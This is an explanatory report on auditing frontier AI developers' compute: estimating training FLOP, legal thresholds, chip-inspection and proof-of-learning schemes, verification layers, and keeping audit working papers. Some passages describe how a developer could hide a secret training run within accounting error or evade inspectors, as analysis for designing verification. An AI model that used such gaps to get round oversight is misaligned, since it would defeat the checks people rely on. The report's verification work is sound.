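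A cloud provider's bills show the type and number of chips a developer rented and the hours of use. The developer would find the bills hard to alter because the provider has the originals.

None of these records shows which chips worked on a particular model. For that, the auditor needs the logs of the scheduling software, which assigns chips to jobs and records when each job starts and stops. The developer controls these logs, but the auditor can check them against the other records. The chip-hours in the logs plus the idle chip-hours should equal the total available according to the inventory and cloud bills.

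*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that each company keep one database of all its computing jobs, recording each job's chip type, time, and user or account. The company would convert hours on different chips into a common unit, such as hours on Nvidia's H100 chip, and estimate how much capacity was idle because chips were held as spares, equipment had broken down, or new racks were not yet in service. It might publish the totals every two weeks, and a third-party auditor would then verify them.

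### Two estimates of a training run

The first standard estimate uses the hardware:

FLOP = chips × peak FLOP per second × utilisation × seconds.

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that goes into useful work. It is well below 100 per cent because chips often wait for data from memory or from one another. Suppose that a developer trains a model on 20,000 chips, each with a peak of 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per second, for 90 days (7.776 million seconds) at 40 per cent utilisation. (This example is also invented.) The total is

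2 × 10<sup>4</sup> × 10<sup>15</sup> × 0.4 × 7.776 × 10<sup>6</sup> ≈ 6.2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP.

The second estimate uses the model:

FLOP ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens.

Parameters are the model's weights, and tokens are the words and word fragments it learns from. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, and the formula counts only these active ones. For each token, the chips do about two operations per active parameter (a multiplication and an addition) to make a prediction, and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameter. If the developer's model has 5 × 10<sup>11</sup> active parameters and learned from 2 × 10<sup>13</sup> tokens, the total is

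6 × 5 × 10<sup>11</sup> × 2 × 10<sup>13</sup> = 6 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP.

The two results differ by about 4 per cent. The close match is reassuring because data-centre staff can supply the inputs for the first estimate and research staff those for the second, so both groups would probably have to be involved in producing a false figure.

Utilisation is usually the least certain input. Meta reported utilisation of between 38 and 43 per cent when it trained the largest Llama 3.1 model in 2024, depending on how it had arranged the chips. In the invented example, 35 per cent utilisation gives 5.4 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP and 45 per cent gives 7.0 × 10<sup>25</sup>. The difference, about 1.6 × 10<sup>25</sup>, is more than the 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP at which European law starts to treat a model as a possible systemic risk. A developer that claimed 35 per cent and achieved 45 could therefore have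 hidden the training of a second model above the European threshold in the same 90 days.

The margin matters much less if the auditor only has to say whether this run crossed a legal threshold. The run used more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP at any plausible utilisation. To reach the 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP threshold in California's law, the chips would have needed 64 per cent utilisation, far above what Meta reported. An auditor could accept a rough figure here and save detailed measurement for runs close to a threshold.

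The Chinese company DeepSeek published enough about its V3 model, released in December 2024, to compare the computation needed for training with the chip time used. V3 has 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. DeepSeek reported 2.664 million chip-hours for this training. At the chips' peak speed for ordinary 16-bit arithmetic, about 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per second, the two figures imply a utilisation of about 35 per cent. But V3 did much of its training in 8-bit arithmetic, for which the same chips have twice the peak speed, and measured against that speed utilisation was only about 17 per cent. An auditor who combined the 8-bit peak speed with the 35 per cent utilisation would estimate twice as much computation as the training used.

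### What counts as training

Honest estimates can also differ because developers count different things. To save memory, chips often discard intermediate results during training and calculate them again later. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the example of a developer that reports a run of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP on chips that actually performed 1.5 × 10<sup>25</sup>. The developer's figure is correct for the operations the model needed, but an inspector who reads the chips' counters will find 50 per cent more.

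The model formula can also undercount compute. If the auditor enters only the tokens from the first long phase of training, the result will omit later reinforcement learning, in which the model may generate millions of practice answers. It will also omit failed runs and the compute used to generate training material with other models.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) describe which compute developers should count under the AI Act. Developers generally count all compute that contributed to the model's abilities. If a developer generates 100 training texts that are not publicly available and trains on the best ten, it counts the compute for all 100. It may leave out safety tests, repeated calculations, and exploratory research that only informed its staff.

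The exclusion for safety tests is sensible, because a developer near the threshold would otherwise have a reason to test less. A more generous exclusion applies when a developer trains a small model to imitate a larger one. The developer need not count the compute that went into the larger model, so a very capable model can have a low official total.

*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) proposes seven principles for accounting standards that would be hard to game and would not discourage responsible risk management. Until companies use a common standard of this kind, an auditor should publish the rules used to count compute alongside the total.

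### Compute thresholds in law

| Law | Threshold | What the developer must report or publish |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Above 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP and able to generate language, images or video (an indicative test from the guidelines) | A summary of the training data, and technical documentation that includes training compute, for the authorities on request |
| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | Above 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | A notification to the Commission with the estimated compute and the method |
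| California SB 53 | Above 10<sup>26</sup> operations, including later fine-tuning; the fullest duties apply above $500 million in annual revenue | A safety framework, reports on new models, and serious safety incidents |
| New York RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Above 10<sup>26</sup> operations | A safety framework and serious safety incidents |

The European rules are the most useful to a compute auditor because they make developers report a figure that the auditor can check. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the 10<sup>25</sup> threshold, or of learning that it will. It usually learns this early because it has to reserve chips before training begins. It then reports the figure to two significant digits and explains the approximations. An auditor could later compare this forecast with the logs. The Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose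 models since 2 August 2026, as Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes.

Developers may use any method they judge accurate to within 30 per cent. A developer could therefore estimate 9 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in good faith, decide it need not notify anyone, and turn out to have used 1.17 × 10<sup>25</sup>. An auditor who finds this should correct the figure but would have no grounds to call the estimate dishonest.

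California does not require developers to report how much compute they used. Each company decides for itself whether the law covers its model, so the state might never notice a company that decides wrongly. An executive order of October 2023 required companies to tell the federal government about training runs above 10<sup>26</sup> operations and computing clusters capable of more than 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

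The thresholds also become outdated. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April, in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, that experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the 10<sup>25</sup> figure, which dates from 2023, but that the Commission had not committed to doing so.

### How nuclear inspectors balance the books

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material into weapons, has long experience of auditing quantities it cannot measure exactly. Plant operators keep accounts of their uranium and plutonium. From time to time, usually once a year, they also measure everything on site, and IAEA inspectors check the result by counting containers, weighing some of them and analysing samples. The inspectors then calculate

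unexplained difference = opening stock + receipts − shipments − measured closing stock.

Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kilograms, receives 200 and ships 150. Its books show 550 kilograms, but a measurement gives 547. The missing 3 kilograms could easily be due to chance if the typical measurement error (the standard deviation) is 2 kilograms, but if it is half a kilogram, chance is a very poor explanation and the inspectors need to find another.

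This method works less well at large plants. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb. A plant that processes 8 tonnes a year and measures it to within 1 per cent has an uncertainty of 80 kilograms. In January 2003, Japan disclosed that its Tokai reprocessing plant had recovered 206 kilograms less plutonium over 25 years than calculated, about 3 per cent of the total. Japanese officials later attributed most of this to waste, radioactive decay and earlier overestimates, which left 59 kilograms unexplained. Partly because of such gaps, the IAEA also relies on cameras, seals and unannounced visits.

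An auditor can draw up a similar balance for chips, with total capacity in place of the stock. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes how a data-centre operator could add up its declared and verified uses and show that too little capacity remained for a forbidden training run. Suppose a developer has 100,000 chips, which provide 216 million chip-hours over 90 days. Its logs account for 192 million and its maintenance records for another 15 million. The remaining 9 million, though only 4 per cent of the total, would be enough for 1.3 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP with the chips and utilisation of the earlier example, which is more than the European threshold.

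Even a small percentage error can therefore leave room for a secret training run, and the larger the developer, the larger that run could be. Dean and Larsen argue that extra auditing measures could keep the error in a company's disclosure to about 6 per cent, even if the company had strong reasons to cheat. Six per cent of this developer's capacity would be about 1.9 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. Disclosures that accurate would show whether a company has moved half its chips from research to serving customers, but they could not rule out a secret training run just above 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP.

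The analogy with nuclear material accounting fails because compute leaves no material behind. Plutonium that was in a store in January must still be somewhere in December, and inspectors who doubt a measurement can usually repeat it. A chip that spent 90 days training a model looks the same as one that sat idle. An auditor can recount the chips later, but if the logs are missing, there may be no way to establish how long the chips ran. There is also no fixed threshold like the IAEA's 8 kilograms of plutonium, roughly the amount needed for a bomb, because better training methods keep reducing the compute a developer needs for a given level of ability.

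An auditor can partly overcome the first problem by measuring while the chips are running. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes sensors outside the chips that could help count the hours the chips are active. Active hours still leave a wide range of possible values for the computing power used, because utilisation can vary from below 1 per cent to around 90 per cent depending on the task and the equipment. Auditors would therefore also have to check what the chips were doing.

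### Who could do the counting

To bill their customers, cloud providers such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google already record most of what an auditor would need. They know which chips each customer had and for how long, which limits how much compute the customer could have used. Many can refine this estimate with data on power use and chip activity, usually without reading the customer's code or data. They would also have few customers to watch, because a run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in 90 days would need about 32,000 of the chips in the earlier example.

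Avellar and Grunewald set out a procedure for measuring a developer's compute in connection with American export controls. Twice a year, the provider would calculate each large customer's compute from allocation and billing records, check the sum against all the hours it had billed, and report to the government or an accredited auditor. A customer could evade the count by dividing its work among several providers, so Avellar and Grunewald want providers to share information, as banks do to detect fraud.

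The main objection to relying on cloud records is that the providers are not neutral. Microsoft owns a large stake in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic, so all three gain when those developers advance quickly. Google also trains its own models in its own data centres, so it is both provider and customer. Cloud records are good evidence, but somebody without a stake in the developer should check them.

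Chipmakers know how many chips they have sold, but often don't know who ended up with them, because many chips pass through distributors and resellers. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes placing a secure processor beside each chip to attach a "receipt" to every intermediate result, recording how much computation had gone into it. An auditor could trace the receipts back to the start of training and add up the FLOP behind a finished model. This would remove much of the guesswork about utilisation, but it depends on new hardware, so it would miss runs on older chips. It would also require careful bookkeeping to avoid counting the same work twice.

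An accounting firm could do much of this work, because financial auditors already confirm that a company's expensive equipment exists and that invoices match payments. They would need engineers to judge a utilisation figure or notice gaps in a log. California law may soon affect which firms can do this work. Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 1405 and SB 813 in September 2026, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. From 2029, anyone who audits the controls a developer needs to comply with state law must register with the state and may not evaluate their own earlier work. A firm that had designed a developer's compute log therefore could not audit that log.

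A peer body such as the planned SAFA could set common rules for converting chips and counting operations, and its engineers would quickly recognise an implausible utilisation figure. But compute totals reveal a company's plans to its rivals, so the body could reasonably write the rules and leave the count to an outside auditor. The auditor would use the cloud providers' records as well as the developer's. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* also favours having third-party auditors, with extensive access inside the companies, check how they allocate compute.

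### How little outsiders can tell

Without such access, even experts can be unsure which models cross a threshold. The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* reported that when the EU published its guidelines in July 2025, the research organisation Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models above 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP and another 126 that might be. Epoch therefore could not confidently classify nearly four in ten of these models. In April 2026, Bertuzzi could say only that "tens of models" would probably pass 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in the coming months.

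Estimates for individual models are also rough. Epoch used xAI's public remarks about training to estimate that Grok 4, released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. Epoch calls an estimate "confident" if it expects to be right to within a factor of about three, which for a model of this size would mean a range of 1.7 × 10<sup>26</sup> to 1.5 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP. Epoch also concluded that OpenAI had probably trained GPT-5 with less compute than the older GPT-4.5, so outsiders cannot assume that a newer and better model took more.

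The uncertainty grows quickly when a developer publishes neither the size of its model nor the amount of training data. In an invented example, an analyst infers from a 2026 model's speed and price that it has between 2 × 10<sup>11</sup> and 10<sup>12</sup> active parameters, and guesses that it was trained on between 1.5 × 10<sup>13</sup> and 4 × 10<sup>13</sup> tokens. The model formula then gives anything from 1.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> to 2.4 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. The highest figure is about 13 times the lowest, and the analyst cannot tell whether California's law covers the model. An auditor who could see the developer's figures for model size and training data would usually have an answer in minutes, and could spend the rest of the audit checking those figures.

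## Checking what the computing power was used for

A compute total does not show whether a developer's chips trained a new model, answered customers' questions or ran experiments. Suppose a developer promises not to train anything larger than its current model for six months, and its chips stay as busy as before. The company may be serving more customers or breaking its promise, and the total could be the same either way.

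The auditor needs the developer to declare what its chips were doing, and needs a way to test the declaration without repeating all the computation.

### Shavit's scheme

Much of the later work builds on a design that Yonadav Shavit, then a researcher at Harvard, set out in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Chinchilla was a language model that DeepMind had trained a year earlier.

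A large model does not fit into one chip's memory, so during training each chip holds a slice of the model's weights. In Shavit's scheme, the chip's firmware (its built-in control software) stops the chip briefly at random moments and copies this slice to the developer's own storage. It also records a hash of the copy, which is a short code calculated from its contents. Even a tiny change to the copy produces a different hash, and nobody can reconstruct the copy from the hash.

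The developer keeps a transcript of every training run, which contains the training data in the order they were used, the settings, and the saved checkpoints. An inspector who finds a hash on a chip asks for the transcript of the run that produced it. Each hash covers a slice of millions or billions of numbers, so an unrelated run is extremely unlikely to produce the same hash.

The inspector still has to check whether the transcript is true. Repeating the whole run would take as much computing power as the original and would not give exactly the same weights, because the chips' calculations vary slightly each time. Instead, the inspector picks some pairs of neighbouring checkpoints, trains the model from the earlier one in each pair on the declared data, and checks whether the result is close enough to the later one. Shavit took this step from "proof of learning", a method that other researchers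 had published in 2021 to help settle who owns a model.

Inspectors also need to know which chips exist. Shavit proposes a register of chip owners. Governments could start it at the factories, since fewer than two dozen plants worldwide could make such advanced chips in 2023. Inspectors would pick chips from the register at random, confirm their serial numbers, read the recorded hashes and look for signs of tampering.

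Inspectors would not have to examine many chips. Suppose the legal limit is about 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP and a developer with 100,000 chips secretly trains a model using twice that amount. If each chip performs 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second, the half of the run above the limit would occupy 314 chips for a year. If each chip saves a copy of its part of the model every ten days on average, inspectors who examine 771 chips a year have a 90 per cent chance of finding evidence of the run on at least one. For a limit about 13 times higher, they would need to examine only 60 a year, because a larger run leaves traces on more chips.

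Shavit estimated that about 232 inspectors could watch for training runs of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP worldwide, somewhat fewer than the IAEA had inspecting nuclear material in 2021. The estimate assumes 10 million chips, which is probably too low now, since Nvidia alone shipped nearly 4 million data-centre chips in 2023.

Many chips already in use lack the security features the design needs. Chips used to train AI can also model the climate, and Shavit knew of no simple way for firmware to tell the two uses apart. Some chips would therefore have to be exempt at first, and the inspectors could vouch only for the rest.

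### How many segments to re-run

If a share *f* of the segments between checkpoints is misdeclared and the inspector draws *n* segments at random, the chance of finding at least one misdeclared segment is

1 − (1 − *f*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

If 1 per cent of the segments are misdeclared and the inspector draws 300, the chance of drawing at least one misdeclared segment is 1 − 0.99<sup>300</sup> ≈ 0.95. If only 0.1 per cent are misdeclared, the inspector needs to draw about 3,000 for the same chance.

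The number of segments to re-run depends very little on the length of the run, so checking takes a smaller share of the original compute when a run has many checkpoints. Re-running 300 segments takes 3 per cent of the original compute if the run has 10,000 segments, but 30 per cent if it has 1,000.

The formula assumes that the developer commits to its transcript before learning which segments the inspector will draw, and that re-running a misdeclared segment always exposes it. If re-running exposes it only half the time, the chance of detection in the first example falls from 95 to 78 per cent. Honest segments must also pass every time. If random variation in the chips makes one honest segment in 1,000 fail, an inspector who draws 300 has a 26 per cent chance of at least one false alarm, so a single failure should lead to more tests before anyone makes an accusation.

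Most importantly, the list must include every segment. Inspectors cannot draw segments from a training run that the developer never declared, which is why Shavit's inspectors also examine the chips. Sampling also tends to miss small falsehoods. If one segment in 10,000 is false, an inspector who draws 300 will miss it 97 per cent of the time. To catch it reliably, the inspector needs a test that takes little enough computing power to run on every segment.

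### Checking the training data

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, developed tests of this type. They found that a language model briefly remembers what it has just trained on. It predicts those passages better than comparable passages it has never seen, and the advantage is usually greatest at the next checkpoint and then fades. They measure it as

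memorisation = average loss on unseen passages − loss on the declared passage,

where loss is a measure of how badly the model predicts a text. If a developer says that it used certain passages between checkpoints 7 and 8, their memorisation scores should jump at checkpoint 8. If most of them do not, the developer probably trained on something else. The effect appeared in GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model, and in the Pythia models, which researchers built for studying training. It was clearer in a Pythia model with 1 billion parameters than in one with 70 million.

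An auditor can also use the scores to estimate how much of the declared data the developer left out. In an invented example, the auditor finds the range that contains the lowest 10 per cent of jumps for a set of unseen passages, and 4 per cent of the declared passages fall in that range. Passages that the developer had secretly skipped would behave like unseen ones, so 10 per cent of them would fall there. At most about 4/10, or 40 per cent, of the declared data can therefore be missing.

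Choi and colleagues also require the developer to fix the model's random starting weights and the order of the data in a way the auditor can confirm, which makes it harder to invent a matching training history afterwards. Their checks can add as little as 1.3 per cent to the compute of the original run. In experiments, the checks caught every type of false transcript described in earlier studies of proof of learning, but the researchers do not claim that the checks would catch every possible type.

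The checks will also almost certainly miss a difference of only a few passages. An auditor could use them to support a claim that most of the training data was ordinary text and computer code, but not a claim that the data contained no instructions for making a pathogen.

### What later work changed

Reinforcement learning has since made these checks harder to apply, because a developer cannot fix the order of practice material that the model has not yet generated. Shavit had already noted this difficulty. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Mauricio Baker of the research organisation RAND and his co-authors suggest that auditors could instead check how the model produces the material, but they do not have a tested method. They also note that researchers have done only limited experiments with the memorisation tests. These methods are therefore weakest for the part of training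 that METR is now examining at OpenAI.

Auditors can more easily extend the re-running of samples to other uses of the chips. If a developer says that its chips were serving customers, an auditor can send a random sample of the recorded questions to the declared model and compare the answers. Baker and colleagues think that developers could remove most of the random variation in such answers at low cost. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a way to prove that a particular model produced an answer. The proofs take milliseconds, while those of earlier methods took minutes. The method relies on the observation that two models whose answers differ enough also differ in their internal calculations. It assumes that the developer trained the model correctly, so it cannot replace checks on training.

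Baker and his co-authors divide the problem into four questions: whether the declared jobs ran as described, whether they followed the rules, whether the known chips did anything else, and whether the developer has chips that nobody else knows about. A developer that wanted to cheat would exploit whichever question inspectors were worst at answering, so perfect re-runs of the declared jobs would give little assurance if inspectors could not look for a hidden data centre.

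They then describe six layers of checks, each of which could in principle help answer all four questions. The scheme covers only work that uses thousands of advanced chips for several months.

| Layer | How it would test a declaration | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chips | The chips keep signed records of what they ran | Some versions exist, but current ones are unlikely to withstand a determined government |
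| Network taps | Devices sample the data passing between chips or servers and compare them with the declared job | Analysis is an unsolved problem; the strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Physical sensors | Meters record power use and similar signals, and inspectors re-run samples of the declared work | Technical problems remain, and someone must build the sensors and secure clusters |
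| Whistleblower programmes | Employees can confidentially report a false declaration | "Implementation-ready", but of uncertain effectiveness |
| Interviews with staff | Inspectors look for contradictions between accounts | Simple and already familiar from other fields, but of uncertain effectiveness |
| National intelligence | Governments look for hidden data centres and undeclared work | Already in use elsewhere, but hard for outsiders to confirm |

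*Verifying International Agreements on AI* concludes that the three layers that depend on people could provide some assurance with little preparation, but that a determined government could probably get around the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress. It gives no dates for any of this. The conclusion is based on published research and 18 expert interviews, and RAND issued the report as a working paper before formal peer review.

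The layers that depend on people are promising because large training projects have many participants. OpenAI named 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google named 1,254 for its first Gemini models. A secret shared by this many people is hard to keep, although fewer people may be involved as AI takes over more of the engineering. Employees would also have to believe they could report safely, and the dismissals at OpenAI have probably made that harder to believe.

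### Prototypes and experiments in 2026

Researchers have begun to work on the technical layers. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) concerns the electric current that flows into a chip. Training, serving customers and other work should draw current in different patterns, so a sensor might show that a job was not the one declared. Its references include recordings from Nvidia H200 chips in which experimenters hid periods of training within work declared as serving customers. This is a much better test than comparing openly labelled jobs, because an inspector would be looking for work that somebody had tried to disguise.

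Even with a reliable sensor of this type, an auditor could learn only what kind of work was going on. Baker and his co-authors consider the distinction between training and serving too coarse for most rules, because a rule may allow some training runs and forbid others.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a gateway device that would record the traffic into and out of a group of chips. An inspector could later compare the record with the developer's declaration. The proposal does not cover which jobs to allow or how to find hidden chips. Baker and his co-authors calculate that storing everything from one tap deeper inside a cluster would fill a one-terabyte disk in 0.1 to 10 seconds, so such taps would have to keep only samples or analyse the data immediately.

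The main difficulty with using the chips' own security features is scale. One of these features, confidential computing, lets two parties run an agreed program on private data without seeing each other's data. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), the versions available for AI chips do not yet work across several chips at once, while frontier training uses hundreds or thousands. An auditor could use the feature for a small test on one chip, but not to certify a whole training run.

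### Checking without learning the secrets

Choi and colleagues assume that the auditor may see the training data and the weights, which few developers would agree to. To address this, Shavit proposes bringing the files and the inspector's tests together in a place that neither side controls alone.

During training, the developer gives the inspector only hashes of its transcripts. Later, it brings the files to a neutral facility with a small group of chips and no connection to the outside world. The facility's computers recalculate the hashes to check whether the files are the same ones the developer committed to earlier. They then re-run the chosen segments, check the data against the agreed rules and report only whether each test passed. The developer can watch everything that leaves the building, and the inspector can make sure nobody has tampered with the machines.

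Such a report reveals very little. Three hundred pass-or-fail answers contain at most 300 bits, or less than 40 bytes, while a single checkpoint can take up terabytes. The developer would still want to inspect the test program or limit what it can do, so that nobody could design questions to extract a particular secret.

The United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on a similar problem between 1996 and 2002. They wanted inspectors to be able to confirm that a sealed container held weapons plutonium without learning the weapon's design. Their prototypes measured radiation behind a barrier and showed inspectors only a green or red light for each agreed property. The equipment worked in demonstrations, but the governments never put it into regular use. Each side had to trust that the equipment gave correct results and did not leak secret information, and both sides would need the same assurance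 about a neutral AI facility.

A failed check alone is a poor basis for an accusation, because an inspector who sees only "fail" cannot tell a false declaration from a software fault or ordinary variation between chips. Baker and colleagues suggest that the two sides could agree in advance on a limited amount of extra information to show which part of a declaration needs another look. More intrusive checks could follow if the developer's explanation did not resolve the doubt.

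The UK AI Security Institute has already tested part of this approach in a pilot of confidential safety evaluations with Anthropic and OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy technology. The pilot was easier than re-running segments of a frontier training run, but it gave a government tester and a developer some practice with a shared system.

### A neutral laboratory, a state inspectorate or rival companies

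A neutral laboratory is the best place to re-run training segments, because it can do so without handing the files to a government or a competitor. It would need the same types of chips as the developers, since results depend partly on the hardware. Google designs its own chips and might have to supply them to the laboratory checking its work, which could be awkward. The laboratory would have no power to enter a data centre, so it could test only what developers brought to it.

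A state inspectorate can have the power to demand entry, count chips and punish a refusal, and its government's intelligence agencies may know about data centres that a private auditor would never find. This makes it the strongest candidate to search for undeclared work by companies within one country. It is much less welcome across borders, because a government would suspect another country's inspectors of spying.

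In arms control, American and Soviet inspectors checked each other's weapons directly, while the IAEA inspects on behalf of many countries. Baker and his co-authors think that a third-party inspector would be easier to trust but slower to set up, and would lack the intelligence services of a major power. They mention a compromise in which a national inspection office hires citizens of other countries to conduct interviews.

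Rival companies have the most relevant knowledge. Shavit suggested that developers could publish hashes of their transcripts and help one another check them with simple tests. But a full transcript contains the data and settings a competitor would most want, so the rivals would probably need a neutral laboratory anyway.

Rival companies that inspect one another would also find it hard to keep their tests secret, because the people who know the tests would work for the companies that must pass them. Shavit expects inspectors to hold some tests back, as the IAEA does, so that a developer cannot be sure a false transcript will pass. The most sensible division of work would be for company engineers to help design the published tests, an independent laboratory to add its own and run them all, and a state inspectorate to look for undeclared chips and jobs.

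### What the employees' letter asks for

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They warned that AI companies might be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outpace people's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop technical and governance tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They wanted the option to slow down later, and The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* stresses that they did not call for a stop or a pause.

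Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter, and its signatories included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. A count quoted in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* found that 9.8 per cent of Anthropic's employees had signed, compared with 3.3 per cent at OpenAI and 1.9 per cent at Google and its DeepMind division. By early August the letter had 1,324 signatories, according to the software developer Simon Willison.

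The letter does not specify the tools. Fortune (2026) called its language careful and slightly vague, which probably helped attract signatures from people who disagree about how urgent a slowdown is. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI was more specific in his own statement. He wanted to begin with more openness in the United States about frontier training, the use of models inside companies and the pace of progress, and to build the capacity for international coordination that countries could verify.

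Shavit's scheme would cover only part of this, because it is designed to detect large training runs. A company that automates its research may also run thousands of copies of an existing model to write code and plan experiments. The power readings could be much the same as when the model answers customers. To tell the two uses apart, an inspector would have to know who had given the model its tasks and what the tasks were, which would require access to some of the company's most sensitive records. Governments would face the same difficulty if they adopted the speed limits on recursive self-improvement that Amodei later proposed.

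They would also have to agree on a rule for inspectors to check. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements or ways to verify them. Only four set compute thresholds, and they would prohibit training above levels ranging from 10<sup>24</sup> to 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP. Work on the tools can proceed before a limit is chosen, because a neutral laboratory would re-run segments in the same way under any of them. Shavit recommended in 2023 that companies start building such facilities and let nonprofits and government bodies practise chip inspections in their data centres. Neither step requires a treaty.

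## Who holds the audit working papers

Auditors publish only a small part of what they learn, whether they re-run part of a training run or interview the engineers behind it. The rest stays in their working papers. For an audit of a frontier developer, these might contain the audit plan, the exact version of each model tested, the test questions and settings, transcripts of the model's answers, interview notes, and a list of requests the developer refused.

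Suppose an auditor reports that a model failed all 200 attempts to break into a practice network, and a criminal later uses the same model to break into a hospital. The tester may have been unlucky, stopped each attempt after ten minutes, or given the model the wrong tools. The published result would be the same in each case, and an investigator would need the auditor's working papers to tell which had happened. Without them, nobody outside the audit team can check its conclusion. Replacing the auditor also becomes harder, because a successor would have to start again and might never learn of a warning the first auditor had written down.

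Most of this material takes up little space. If each of 10,000 test attempts produces 200,000 tokens, at about four bytes a token, the transcripts take up

10,000 × 200,000 × 4 bytes = 8 gigabytes,

which fits on a cheap memory stick. A model with 10<sup>12</sup> parameters takes up 2 terabytes at two bytes per parameter, and it is worth far more to a thief. An auditor can therefore keep the transcripts but will usually have to leave the model with the developer. If the developer later deletes that version, an investigator can still read what the model did but cannot repeat the test.

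### Arthur Andersen and Enron

American accountants normally keep the papers of their own audits. The current rules date from a case in which Arthur Andersen, then one of the world's five largest accounting firms, destroyed many of its papers from auditing the energy company Enron. Enron had used outside partnerships to hide losses and debt. On 16 October 2001 it announced a quarterly loss of $618 million, and the SEC began an inquiry the next day.

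Andersen's policy was to keep one central file of material supporting its conclusions and discard most of the rest. On 10 October, a partner told staff at a training meeting that if they destroyed a document under the policy and somebody sued the next day, "that's great". On 23 October, after Andersen learned of the SEC's inquiry, the partner in charge of the Enron audit told his team to follow the policy. Staff shredded paper and deleted files on a large scale until 9 November, the day after the SEC served the firm with a subpoena.

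An Andersen lawyer had also emailed suggested changes to a memo about Enron's announcement of its loss. She wanted to remove her own name, the reference to legal advice, and wording that implied the firm had found the announcement misleading. Jurors later said that her email had persuaded them more than the shredding had.

In June 2002 a jury convicted Andersen of obstructing justice, and the firm stopped auditing public companies that August. The Supreme Court unanimously overturned the conviction in 2005 because the judge's instructions had allowed the jury to convict without finding that the firm knew it was doing wrong. By then Andersen had lost nearly all of its 28,000 American employees. The criminal case was about the destruction of Enron audit documents, although Transparency Coalition attributes Andersen's collapse to its approval of Enron's accounts.

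The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, passed by Congress in July 2002, made it a crime, punishable by up to 20 years in prison, to destroy records in order to obstruct a federal investigation. It also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a nonprofit body under the SEC's supervision that sets standards for the auditors of public companies and inspects their work. Congress told the board to make auditors keep their working papers for at least seven years.

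### What accountants must record

The PCAOB's *AS 1215* requires that an experienced auditor with no previous connection to the audit be able to understand from the papers what the team did, what evidence it obtained and what it concluded. The papers must also show who did each piece of work, who reviewed it, and when. An experienced auditor here means someone who understands auditing and has studied the client's industry, so the papers need not make sense to a layperson.

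An audit team must keep significant evidence against its conclusion, and a member who disagrees should record the disagreement in the working papers. A team that checks only a sample has to record how it chose the sample, for example every fortieth invoice, starting with number 452. An AI evaluator could likewise record which of many thousands of transcripts a reviewer had read.

If the file contains no record of a procedure, the auditor needs persuasive evidence from elsewhere that it was done, and an oral explanation alone is not enough. The PCAOB first proposed a rule from California law that presumes undocumented work was not done. The background notes to the board's *AS 1215* explain that commenters feared the presumption's effect on lawsuits. The board dropped the wording about a presumption but kept the demand for other evidence. Commenters also thought it would be wasteful to record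 every conversation, and the board agreed that auditors need only record inquiries that are important to a procedure. Auditors may generally discard early drafts, but not documents that contradict the final conclusions.

Auditors have 14 days after releasing their report to complete their file of working papers. The PCAOB shortened the limit from 45 days, according to an SEC notice. The new limit applied to the largest firms first and to smaller ones a year later. Bramwell reports in *New PCAOB Rules Would Push Auditors to Assemble Final Documentation More Quickly* that the shorter limit leaves less opportunity to alter papers improperly. In 2016 Deloitte's Brazilian firm paid $8 million to settle PCAOB charges that included altering papers to mislead inspectors.

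An auditor who releases a report on 1 March 2027 must complete the file by 15 March and keep it until March 2034. After the completion deadline, auditors may add to the file but not remove anything, and each addition needs a date, a name and a reason. A separate SEC rule covers some emails and other records outside the formal file, so that investigators can find opinions not recorded in it.

The PCAOB's standard does not say who owns the working papers. An older standard described them as the auditor's property, but the PCAOB left this out because it did not think assigning property rights would improve documentation. State law can determine ownership instead. In California, for example, the papers belong to the accountant unless the accountant and the client have expressly agreed otherwise. An accountant who owns the papers still may not publish a client's secrets or ignore a subpoena.

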